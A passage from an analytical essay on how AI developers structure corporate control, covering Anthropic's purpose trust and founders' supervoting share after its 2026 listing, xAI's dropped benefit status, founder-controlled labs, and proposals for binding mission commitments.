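If the stockholders have 1,000 votes in total on a general matter, the founders' share has 501 and all the Class A shares together have 499.

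If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish a yearly account of every model release that its safety staff opposed, and the founders were against it, the proposal would fail even with the support of every other stockholder. It would get fewer than 499 votes, because the founders would vote their own Class A shares against it too. In practice the founders' advantage would be larger, since many small investors never vote. If holders cast only 80% of the Class A votes, the founders' single share would account for about 56% of all votes cast. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

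Suppose a director the trust elected persuades the board to delay a profitable model, and both the founders and the public shareholders want that director gone. They could not remove the director even with all 1,000 general votes, because the general vote does not apply to directors the trust elects. The trust elects and removes them with its single Class T share. At OpenAI, by contrast, two thirds of the shareholders can remove a director the Foundation appointed.

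The trustees themselves would have to want the removal. They presumably decide on directors by majority vote, as they do when choosing new trustees. Four of the five trustee positions were filled at the time of the listing, so three trustees would be a majority. The founders do not choose the trustees either. According to Zinner, the existing trustees appoint new ones, and the board's nominating committee gets advance notice. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

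Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for exceptions. One of the trust's four seats also requires another approval. If that seat stayed empty because the approval was hard to get, the trust could again have three directors out of six.

An amendment that reduces the trust's powers is the most complicated of the three. Suppose the founders want to cut its seats from four to three. Under Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the board must normally propose a charter change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. A class of stock also votes separately on a change that would harm its special rights. The founders' 501 votes would provide the majority, but the trust would have chosen four of the seven directors who would have to propose the amendment. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust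 could also refuse its consent in the class vote. A charter can require larger majorities, but the legal minimum already gives the trust two chances to block the change.

The trust agreement may provide a way around both. The 2023 design let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without its trustees' consent, and anyone who can rewrite the trust can decide how it uses its share. If the threshold were still the earlier charter's 85%, stockholders would need 850 of the 1,000 votes in today's general vote. The founders' share would supply 501, and the remaining 349 would have to come from about 70% of the Class A shares. The other stockholders have less than half the votes, so they could not change the trust without the founders' share.

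Early critics feared that investors would neutralize the trust when it cost them money. In June, before the founders had their special share, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Investors now cannot win any test based on the general vote unless the founders join them or deadlock, so the founders became the main concern after the listing.

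Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raises a different concern. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock makes this plausible. It has no financial value, the co-founders cannot hold it, and it carries votes on only a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Such a class would make sense if changes to the trust required the employees' approval as well as the founders'.

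"Overrule" may be a little strong, because founders and employees do not appear able to reverse a particular decision by the trustees, such as appointing a cautious director. They would have to change or end the trust's powers, which is slower and more conspicuous. Mowshowitz's one-line summary also omits the voting thresholds, which matter a great deal. If a bare majority of the employees' votes is enough, a popular chief executive could probably get it, but if the threshold is 85%, as in the old stockholder clause, a little over 15% of the employees' votes could block the change.

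Employees are better placed than most investors to know whether the trustees' concerns are justified, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they work for the founders, many own stock whose price could fall if a release is delayed, and Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the company's staff sided with him and threatened to leave. A rule that let founders and employees together override a mission-minded board would have favored Altman in that dispute. So Mowshowitz is probably right to treat their combined power as a serious limit on the trust, even though neither group seems able to act alone.

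### When founders disagree or leave

The founders' share belongs to a limited liability company whose initial members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. While all seven remain, any four of them can decide how to vote the share.

If no majority of the founders can agree, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favor. About 301 of the founders' 501 votes would then count for the proposal and 200 against. With the Class A votes added, it would pass by 600 to 400. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide the outcome while the founders are divided. Amodei's proxies could matter then, because they presumably carry Class A votes.

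This rule gives the founders a strong reason to compromise. It also means that a minority of the founders who think the others are taking too many risks cannot use the share to stop them. They would need enough allies to deny the others a majority, and even then the decision would go to the public shareholders, who may care more about growth than caution.

According to Lichtenberg, the share ends if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. Until then, each departure concentrates control further, because the required majority is counted only among the founders who remain. With three left, two could presumably direct 50.1% of the general vote in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

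After the founders' share ends, the Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will choose three directors. The trust will still choose four, because its own share does not expire. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust "will run Anthropic" once enough founders have gone. That goes too far if it means managing the business. Popular AI notes that Anthropic said in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, and their main power is still to choose directors. But the trust would no longer face a united group with a permanent majority on everything else, and its four directors would probably be the strongest force in the company. Investors might also find it easier to organize against the trust, depending on what the override requires once there is no founders' share.

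### What came from OpenAI

Anthropic's plan for the trust predates the two events at OpenAI that would most obviously explain it, the board's dismissal of Altman and the recapitalization. Morley and colleagues published their account on 28 October 2023, about three weeks before the dismissal and two years to the day before the recapitalization closed. Anthropic had created the trust's stock months earlier. Its founders had all worked at OpenAI and knew its capped-profit design, but Anthropic explained the trust as a remedy for the weak incentives of a PBC's directors, a problem that is not specific to OpenAI.

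The founders' share of control came later. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time. Two people familiar with the plan said it was meant to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. A month later Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. As the headline suggests, the model was the data company Palantir, whose founders also kept control after listing. Neither Anthropic nor its advisers appear to have credited OpenAI's experience for any part of the design, though it could in principle have influenced the founders' share.

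The founders' share would not have prevented a crisis like OpenAI's either. Boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives, and the trust appointed four of Anthropic's seven directors. Unless the company's charter or bylaws require a larger majority, those four could dismiss Amodei even if the founders objected. This suggests that Anthropic's main lesson from November 2023 was not that a mission-minded board can remove a chief executive too easily.

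OpenAI cannot leave its agreement with California without the state's consent, whereas Anthropic's protections depend on its own founders, employees, trustees and directors. If all of them agreed to abolish the trust, no public official would have a contract to enforce. But no official can bargain the trust away, and Anthropic's arrangement doesn't rely on an attorney general continuing to monitor it.

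### The listing and what people made of it

The listing took less than six months. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, which it said gave it the option to go public after the Securities and Exchange Commission's review. It filed its plans publicly on 26 October. The registration took effect on 18 November, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share that day. Trading on the Nasdaq was to begin the next day under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026).

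Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares by the closing on 20 November. At the same time, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of stock without general voting rights in a private sale. Zinner estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the two sales.

Investors did not seem to mind the lack of control. Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the main offering of $81.3 billion was the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day.

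Like OpenAI's funding after the recapitalization, the record offering suggests that investors will accept a mission-minded board if their returns are unlimited. It is weaker evidence that they approve of the trust, since some may expect the trustees never to do anything that costs investors money.

Large institutional investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, with little success among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. That doesn't show that founders'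 control improves a company, because the most promising companies can demand the most from investors and would probably have done well under other voting rules too.

Anthropic's founders can defend their supervoting shares as protection for the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observed that both the shares and the trust keep power away from whoever buys the most stock. An activist investor who wanted Anthropic to cut its safety research could not win a vote to do so. But the shares protect any decision the founders make, including one to release a dangerous model. Only the trust can act against the founders to protect the mission, and the founders' shares strengthen it only against investors.

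Outside investors also lost the right to elect their own director. Before the listing, preferred stockholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and common stockholders elected the two Amodeis. Shareholders now fill all three seats in a general vote, in which the founders hold a majority. Anthropic is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

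The listing greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Before, they needed 2% of the shares, worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Now the $2 million threshold for listed PBCs applies, which is about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Shareholders could sue because they think Anthropic neglects its mission or because they think it neglects profit.

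The remaining criticism is about the trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. When Anthropic listed, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety.

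When he joined in June, Bernanke praised Anthropic, in a statement the company published, for creating "a unique governance structure" to try to ensure that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. People with his reputation and no stake in the company may find it easier than most to stand up to its founders. But to recognize when a technical decision is dangerous, they depend on what Anthropic's directors and staff tell them. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast about the prospectus, Frazier (2026) asked Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Expert trustees would help, as would a fifth trustee who understands how AI models fail, and the vacant seat gave the trust an obvious opportunity to appoint one.

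## The structures other AI developers chose or abandoned

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that investors do not control chooses most or all of the company's directors. No other large AI developer founded since 2023 appears to have copied this. Where their voting arrangements are public, founders hold voting control. xAI took on a legal duty to consider the public's interests and dropped it within 14 months. Most of these choices came before OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, which therefore cannot have caused them, though OpenAI's earlier troubles may have influenced them.

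Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence under a separate legal structure, possibly one that nonprofit groups use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the leaders thought a single company should not control such powerful technology, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's founders had sold the company before securing its independence, so they had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. Google DeepMind's stated mission is still to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), but Google decides what that means in practice.

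### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk's company X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

That purpose isn't specific to AI. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* uses the same phrase to define the general benefit that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. A company can add a more specific benefit, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge. Its directors must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders, but they don't have to put any of these first unless the company has said it will prioritize a specific benefit. As in Delaware, they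 owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

Nevada also requires an annual report on the company's public benefit. The company's own board prepares the report and only has to use a standard written by an independent organization. This is weaker than the yearly assessment by an outsider that The Decoder understood the law to require of xAI.

CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada records, that xAI had ended its benefit status by 9 May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still pending. Few people noticed the change. A year later, Altman and Fortune (2025) were still citing xAI as an example of a PBC. Neither Musk nor the company appears to have explained the decision.

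A Nevada benefit corporation ends that status by deleting one statement from its articles of incorporation. Holders of at least two thirds of the votes in every class and series of shares must approve the change, including classes that normally have no vote. The same rule applies to a merger that would end the status and to most sales of substantially all the company's property. How xAI's shareholders voted does not appear to be public, but if the company followed the statute, every class of shareholders approved the change.

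Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). The state used to require a two-thirds vote to convert to or from a PBC, and shareholders who objected could have a court set a fair price for their shares. It removed both protections on 16 July 2020, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). A board can now propose dropping PBC status, and a simple majority of the voting stock can approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

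Delaware made the commitment more popular partly by making it easier to abandon, and lawyers presented the change as a way to attract more companies to the form. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) explains that the two-thirds rule had deterred some corporations, which feared investors would worry about being unable to sell the company on good terms.

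Suppose a company has 100 million votes. The founders hold 60 million through common stock, and investors hold 40 million through preferred stock. In Delaware, once the board had proposed ending the company's PBC status, the founders could approve the change by themselves, unless the investors had negotiated a veto. In Nevada, they would also need about 26.7 million of the investors' votes, so investors with a little over 13.3 million votes could stop them.

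Nevada's rule is much stricter, but it did not keep xAI a benefit corporation, probably because only shareholders vote. An investor gives up very little by releasing directors from a duty to consider other people's interests, and may gain from it. A high threshold protects the company's mission only if enough shareholders want to keep it, since no attorney general has to consent.

A company that remains a public benefit corporation (PBC) doesn't have to tell the public much about its mission. The Delaware Code requires a PBC to send stockholders a statement at least every two years on its objectives, how it measures progress and how well it has done. The company has to publish the statement or get an outside certification only if its charter or bylaws require that.

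The PBC form is harder to drop when a body other than the investors has a say, as the Foundation does at OpenAI and the trust does at Anthropic. xAI had no comparable body.

xAI then lost its independence as well. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the combined business on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg explained the merger mainly in financial terms in *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), which described billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue next to SpaceX's.

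SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation with two classes of voting stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten and also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after its listing, enough to choose every director. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he can replace his company's whole board.

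### Companies that rely on their founders

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He had been on the nonprofit board that dismissed Altman, but he changed his mind within days and lost his seat. Business Day (2024) reported that his new company had "a regular for-profit structure" and contrasted it with the OpenAI structure that had made Altman's removal possible.

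When the founders launched the company, they said its business model would insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Co-founder Daniel Gross told Reuters that they wanted investors who "understand, respect and support our mission", which included spending a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market, Capital Brief reported.

Choosing patient investors may work for a while, and it is much simpler than setting up a trust. But investors can change their minds or sell their shares, and an ordinary company's legal form doesn't require its directors to put safety before sales. The arrangement therefore depends on the founders keeping the priorities they had in 2024.

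Thinking Machines Lab combines PBC status with unusually strong founder control. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded it with several OpenAI colleagues in February 2025, and Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* describes it as a PBC. A few months later, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were preparing to invest $2 billion. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* reports that the terms would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

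On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each, so she would win every vote in which she took part. In *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, Palazzolo describes this as effectively a veto over decisions such as firing executives or accepting an offer to buy the company. A board with these rules could not dismiss Murati the way OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

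Drawing on the same coverage, Garfinkle (2025) reported in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team would also receive shares with 100 times the usual votes. Founders who held only 1% of the shares would then have just over half of the shareholder votes. They could presumably choose the board, and in Delaware they could also approve ending the company's PBC status.

Murati would still have a PBC director's duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but no other director could outvote her on how to strike that balance. The company declined to comment on the terms, and Murati does not seem to have explained publicly why she wanted them.

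Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in early 2024. It first built coding agents and later presented itself as America's open frontier laboratory. FutureSearch puts the company's total funding at about $4.6 billion, including a March 2026 round that valued it at $25 billion before the new money. It is unclear whether the company is a PBC or how its founders and investors divide the votes. Releasing models openly may benefit the public, but it does not oblige a company to keep releasing them.

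### Laboratories founded around or after the recapitalization

Founders who started companies in 2026 could read the conditions California and Delaware had set for OpenAI. One of them, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with other senior people from Google. The company is a PBC that aims to speed up science with AI, and it raised $1.2 billion in a first round led by Radical Ventures, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* in early December 2026. It is not clear who elects its board.

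Other new laboratories also attracted large sums:

- Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun started in Paris, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, as reported in Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).
- Flapping Airplanes, which dates from late 2025 and wants to train models with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.
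- Emulate, a company that former DeepMind researchers started, was in talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.
- Noeri, which the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin co-founded, launched with $110 million, as reported by Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*.

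It is unclear whether any of these four has public benefit status. Their investors are buying stakes in the companies, so the companies cannot themselves be charities. A charity could still control one of them, as at OpenAI, but there is no sign that one does.

### Nonprofit laboratories and the companies they create

Some AI developers chose to be nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors to work on AI that is safe by design. LawZero said it was a nonprofit so that market and government pressure would not compromise its work. Safe Superintelligence had given a similar reason for its own structure, insulation from commercial pressure, but it was a for-profit company. Their founders seem to have agreed that commercial pressure was a danger but disagreed about whether a charity was the right protection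 against it.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014 as a nonprofit. It publishes open language models and has also produced companies, including Xnor.ai, which developed AI that runs on small devices and which Apple bought in 2020. Ai2 itself remained a nonprofit, so a charity can turn some of its research into a business without changing its own legal form or moving its main work elsewhere.

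EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build open language models, and became a nonprofit institute in 2023. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) call it a grassroots project motivated by transparency, academic freedom and public benefit. They also describe BigScience, a similar effort in which more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organizations built the model BLOOM. The French government subsidized BigScience's use of a supercomputer.

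These projects show that people can develop language models without selling shares, at least with volunteers or subsidized computing. It is much less certain that such projects could keep up with the largest companies. Even LawZero's starting budget was only about 3% of what AMI raised in its first round. A nonprofit can do valuable research on safety or open models with far less money, but a founder who wants to train the most capable models has reason to look for investors.

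FutureHouse took a path closer to OpenAI's. It launched in 2023 as a nonprofit that builds AI agents for scientific research, with funding from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In November 2025 it created a for-profit company, Edison Scientific, to develop and sell that technology. FutureHouse announced the company about a week after OpenAI's recapitalization closed, so it had almost certainly planned the move before then.

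Edison's spinout from FutureHouse raises the same questions about price, conflicts of interest and control as OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary did, and the terms of the spinout are unclear. The transfer is easier to defend if the charity keeps a substantial research program of its own than if it gives up nearly all its staff and technology, as OpenAI's nonprofit eventually did.

### The choices compared

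The table marks each choice as before or after October 2025. Where a company's voting rules are not public, the default is that shareholders elect the board and vote on charter changes.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can change the mission | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC that a charity controls | OpenAI Foundation | The company, with the Foundation's approval | October 2025 |
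| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | Trust elects four directors, stockholders three | Board and stockholders | Trust in 2023 (before); founders' share in 2026 (after) |
| xAI | Benefit corporation, then ordinary company, now part of SpaceX | Musk, through his SpaceX votes | Musk, through the same votes | Status dropped by May 2024 (before); SpaceX in February 2026 (after) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary for-profit when last reported, in 2024 | Not public | Not public | 2024 (before) |
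| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Shareholders, with 100 times the votes for founders' shares under the reported terms | Board and shareholders, with Murati able to outvote other directors under the same terms | 2025 (before) |
| Reflection AI | For-profit; PBC status unclear | Not public | Not public | 2024 (before) |
| Discovery Loop | PBC | Not public | Not public | 2026 (after) |
| AMI, Emulate, Flapping Airplanes, Noeri | For-profit; PBC status unclear | Not public | Not public | Late 2025 and 2026 (mostly after) |
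| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | No independent board | Google | 2014 (before) |
| LawZero, Ai2, EleutherAI | Nonprofit | Usually a nonprofit's existing directors | Board, within the limits of charity law | 2025, 2014 and 2023 (before) |
| Edison Scientific | For-profit that a nonprofit created | Not public | Not public | November 2025 (after) |

The clearest pattern is that well-funded new developers avoided organizing as charities. The usual way of identifying these companies exaggerates the pattern, because a list of laboratories that raised large sums from investors excludes nonprofits almost by definition. Stronger evidence is that none of these companies is known to have placed itself under a charity's control, which would have let it sell shares while keeping investors from choosing the board.

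Public benefit corporation (PBC) status was common but not standard. Thinking Machines Lab and Discovery Loop adopted it, Safe Superintelligence did not, and xAI gave it up. There is strong evidence of founder control at Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, but too little is public about the other companies to call it the norm.

### Why founders may have chosen these forms

The need for capital probably explains why the operating companies are not charities. Fortune reported that Altman said raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", though he was explaining why OpenAI would not become one. The need for capital is a weaker explanation for why charities do not control those companies, since investors kept funding OpenAI after the recapitalization. But founders choosing a legal structure in 2024 or early 2025 did not know that would happen.

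Investors were giving up control to founders they wanted to back, so their demands explain less about these structures than one might expect. Greg Sands, a venture capitalist, told Garfinkle that Murati's vote solved a common problem for founders, since investors gain board seats with each funding round and can end up running the board. Don Butler, another investor, thought the money was still fairly safe because a large technology company would probably buy a failed laboratory for its staff. The investment in effect gave investors a chance to own part of "the next Meta, the next Google".

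These investors cared more about their returns than about who ran the board, so a founder with Murati's bargaining power could perhaps have asked for an independent trust instead of a personal veto. Most founders could not have obtained either. Nnamdi Okike, also a venture capitalist, expected such vetoes to stay rare because they defeat the purpose of having a board.

Founders' own preferences fit the evidence best. Sutskever and Murati were both senior figures at OpenAI when its nonprofit board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. They might naturally want a company where that could not happen, but neither appears to have given this as a reason. Reflection AI also seems not to have stated a reason for its legal form.

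A founder who already has control can still benefit from PBC status. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, cites the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who tried to keep it focused on serving users rather than on profit. They adopted a plan that would have diluted the stake of eBay, a minority shareholder, if it bought more stock. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down the plan because directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not defend a policy of not seeking value for its stockholders. A PBC's directors have much more freedom to put a mission ahead of profit, so the status can protect founders from their investors, even if it gives the public little protection from the founders' own decisions.

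Fear of state supervision is the explanation with the least support. No founder of these companies is known to have cited it, and xAI had dropped its PBC status and Safe Superintelligence had started as an ordinary company before Jennings opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024. Variant suggests that laboratories adopt PBC status partly as a signal to regulators, which would mean they want officials to notice their mission. A founder starting a company now might well want to avoid conditions like OpenAI's, though a company with no charity in its structure could still face a consumer lawsuit like Bonta's.

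## Proposals for mission commitments that are harder to undo

While most new developers left their missions in the hands of founders and investors, some critics of OpenAI's restructuring were working out what a stronger commitment would need. Not for Private Gain pointed out in its April 2025 letter to the attorneys general that OpenAI's 2019 safeguards had not stopped its own managers from trying to remove them. The campaigners, who included three Nobel laureates according to Weiss (2026), therefore asked for a duty to put the mission first, which attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest could all enforce in court.

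Legal scholars disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, is mainly about "drift", a company's gradual departure from its mission under pressure from investors and staff. But Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warn that the people guarding a mission may also go too far, hurting both investors and the mission itself. Reducing one of these risks tends to increase the other.

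The table compares seven designs. A developer could combine several of them.

| Design | Who holds the power | Who can change the terms | Who can sue | What investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nonprofit board | Directors who serve only the charity | The charity's board, within charity law | Attorneys general and the charity's directors | Ordinary stock, but little say over the board |
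| Mission duty in the company's certificate | The company's directors | Board and stockholders, plus anyone with a veto | Mainly stockholders | Ordinary stock that ranks below the mission |
| Special share with a veto | The share's holder | Nobody without the holder's consent | The holder | Ordinary stock, with some decisions off limits |
| Perpetual purpose trust | Trustees | Whoever the trust deed names | Whoever the deed names | Ordinary stock, and sometimes a way to override the trustees |
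| Independent charity | The charity over its grants, investors over the company | Each board for its own organization | Attorneys general, but only over the charity | Ordinary stock and full control |
| Contract with a named outsider | The outsider, on the promises listed | Company and outsider together | The outsider | Ordinary stock and some risk of lawsuits |
| Duty to publish changes | Nobody new | Depends on where the duty is written | A state or a named outsider | Everything they would have had anyway |

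### A separate board and a binding certificate

A charity's board can do little to restrain a company if the same people run both. The April 2025 letter called for a nonprofit board with its own staff and budget, a majority of directors with no personal interest in the company, and enough expertise to notice when the company was acting against the mission. The attorneys general obtained two directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's board now has 11 directors.

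A rule about board seats would miss some conflicts of interest. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A director who served only the charity could have similar business ties, so the rule should also cover customers, suppliers and shared investments.

A separate board can still be weak if it has no staff of its own. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and the campaigners asked whether its board had its own lawyers. No rule about who sits on a board would have prevented Altman's reinstatement in 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated.

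The campaigners also wanted OpenAI's commitments in its certificate of incorporation. A company can quickly rewrite a web page, but changing the certificate normally requires votes by both the board and the stockholders. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that Delaware lets a company put almost any rule about its directors' powers in the certificate. OpenAI's certificate has the mission-only rule for safety and security, but the campaigners wanted the rule to cover every decision and to prioritize the Charter as well as the mission.

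A rule like this needs somebody with a reason to enforce it. In May 2025, more than ten years after Delaware created the PBC, the campaigners knew of no reported case in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. They therefore paired the rule with a nonprofit that could dismiss the company's directors and executives. Alternatively, they suggested, the certificate could include an enforcement regime at least as independent as oversight by the attorneys general. They did not explain how that regime would work, and it is probably the hardest part to draft.

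### Special shares and purpose trusts

A special share lets its holder block certain decisions, no matter how many ordinary shares others own. The Foundation's Class N shares give it this power, along with the power to appoint directors. The vetoes listed in the agreement with the California Attorney General include one over changes to the company's corporate governance guidelines, but none over changes to the Charter or to OpenAI's safety frameworks. A veto covers only the decisions its drafters anticipated, and it cannot make a company do anything new.

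Investors can accept a veto fairly easily because they know in advance which decisions it covers. The bigger risk is that its holder never uses it. The Foundation also owns ordinary stock, so it loses money whenever a veto lowers the share price. A drafter could avoid this conflict by giving the special share to a body with no financial stake in the company.

A purpose trust can be that body, and it can last indefinitely. Its deed can specify who chooses the trustees, who can amend the terms and who can sue the trustees. The right to sue needs particular care because the trust has no owners to complain, and an attorney general may have no role either if the trust's purpose is not charitable.

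Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a crisis like OpenAI's because a large enough majority of stockholders could override its trustees, a mechanism they call a "kill switch". They wrote in May 2026, before the founders' controlling share made it unrealistic for investors to use the switch alone.

A deed that is too easy to amend gives investors power over the trust, but if nobody can amend it, bad trustees may stay in place for decades. A possible compromise is to let a court remove individual trustees for neglect or disloyalty, while making it much harder to end the trust itself.

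### An independent charity, outside enforcers and public notice

Eyes On OpenAI, the California coalition, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, as Blue Cross of California had. This would have addressed a conflict of interest over grants as well as the question of price, because an independent charity would have no reason to use its grants to protect or promote OpenAI's products. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain worried that the Foundation might avoid paying for research that exposed dangers in OpenAI's own models, or might favor job training that taught people to use ChatGPT.

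But an independent charity without votes would have no say over the technology, which was also ProMarket's objection to OpenAI's original plan. The states could in principle have divided the work between two charities. One would own the ordinary shares and make grants, while the other, with no financial stake, would hold the Class N shares and run the safety committee. The charity overseeing safety would then have no stake in the warrant, which now rewards the Foundation for the company's rapid growth. It would need a guaranteed income so that it didn't depend financially on the company it was supposed to restrain.

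A developer could also make certain promises in a contract with a named outsider, such as a university or a safety research group, which could sue if the developer broke them. Unlike Musk, the outsider would not need to prove that a donation had created a trust, because it could rely on the contract. It would need regular information from the company, because Musk's case shows the risk of waiting too long to sue. Investors would probably want a limit on damages, but this need not weaken the arrangement much if the outsider can get a court order to make the company comply.

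The weakness of a contract with an outsider is that the parties can agree to change it. A company could offer the outsider a large donation to release it from a promise. This would be harder if several outsiders could each sue alone to enforce the promise.

A duty to publish changes would be the least burdensome of the seven designs. Without one, readers had to compare OpenAI's tax forms, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* did, to notice that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

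In April 2026, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The same document left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, and gave no reason. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project. This may overstate the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website five months later. Readers could not tell which document took priority. A duty to publish and explain each change would have required OpenAI to tell them.

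A company can weaken its commitments even after publishing them, and penalties can encourage this by giving its lawyers good reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, under which California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Not For Private Gain describes it as a watered-down version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document includes working with third parties to test models, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

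### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". It left the details for later but suggested that a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

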